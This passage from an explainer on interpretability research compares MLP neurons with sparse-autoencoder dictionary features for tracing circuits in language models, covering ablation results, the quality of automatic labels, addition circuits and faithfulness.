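Without any change, 28% of responses were harmful. The group that responds to the word "ridiculous" is the most informative, because the word has nothing to do with medicine and a researcher might not have thought to test it. Across versions of the prompt, a higher attribution score for this group also correlated with more harmful answers (0.71).

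The label for the group in the last row may be misleading. It refers to medication, but the researchers think the group's neurons support following instructions in general. If they are right, setting the group to zero prevented harmful answers without revealing anything specific about pills. Ablation can also make responses incoherent. With the "pills safety redirect" group at zero, 21% of responses were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

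### What dictionaries may still do better

The comparisons of circuit size do not show that a neuron is as easy to understand as a dictionary feature. Arora and colleagues examined neurons from a circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes its role in choosing a verb fairly clear. But a neuron in layer 30 activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The automatic labels treat positive and negative activations separately, which helps, but the reader still has to work out why one neuron responds to both groups of words.

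Addition is a more extreme case. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, some neurons' attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For every possible last digit, at least one neuron's score distinguished it from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, where 0.5 is chance. A search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 found nothing similar, so searching through many neurons doesn't by itself explain the result. Yet the automatic label for a neuron that contributes when the sum ends in 7 is about years in discussions of US presidents, with 2017 and 1797 as examples. Both years end in 7, but few readers would connect the label with addition.

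Poor labels are a problem for dictionaries too, as *Circuit Tracing* showed with its addition features. In the neuron search, the researchers had to label every sum by its last digit before they could find the relevant neurons. With a dictionary, one can look through features before choosing a task, which is an advantage if the goal is to discover something unexpected. The result with "ridiculous" shows that neurons can also help with this, but it depended on a large set of variations on a single prompt.

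Individual dictionary features are also easier to reuse. A feature has the same direction and label wherever it appears, while *ADAG* groups neurons using a particular set of prompts, and another set may produce different groups. Single neurons are reusable in principle, like the one that helps name capitals, but many concepts involve more than one. In a test on antonyms in nine languages, Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons that distinguished the languages and tens that distinguished meanings such as "hot", but no single neuron that controlled the output language and none that represented "opposite" on every prompt. A dictionary that combined such neurons into a few clear features would be useful even if it didn't make circuits more faithful.

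The tie in circuit size also applies only to the dictionaries tested, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, which are collections of ordinary SAEs. The studies did not include end-to-end SAEs, which need fewer active features, or score transcoder features and neurons side by side in the same model, so better dictionaries could still produce smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a better dictionary should compare it with MLP neurons, which seems right given how much the choice of MLP outputs affected earlier results.

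Neurons have a practical advantage for now, because researchers can trace them in any model without first training a dictionary, and there is no error term. For *ADAG*, researchers traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors, and also ran the method on Qwen3 32B, which is four times the size of the Llama model.

However, the clearest results come from simple tasks, in which the right verb depends on whether one noun is singular or plural. A task that combines many pieces of information may need more than a few hundred units. Even on the agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. No one could read a circuit of that size, whether its units were neurons or dictionary features. Better labels or larger groups might make it manageable, but none of these studies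 scored the labels of neurons and dictionary features on the same circuits, so they don't show which would be easier to understand.
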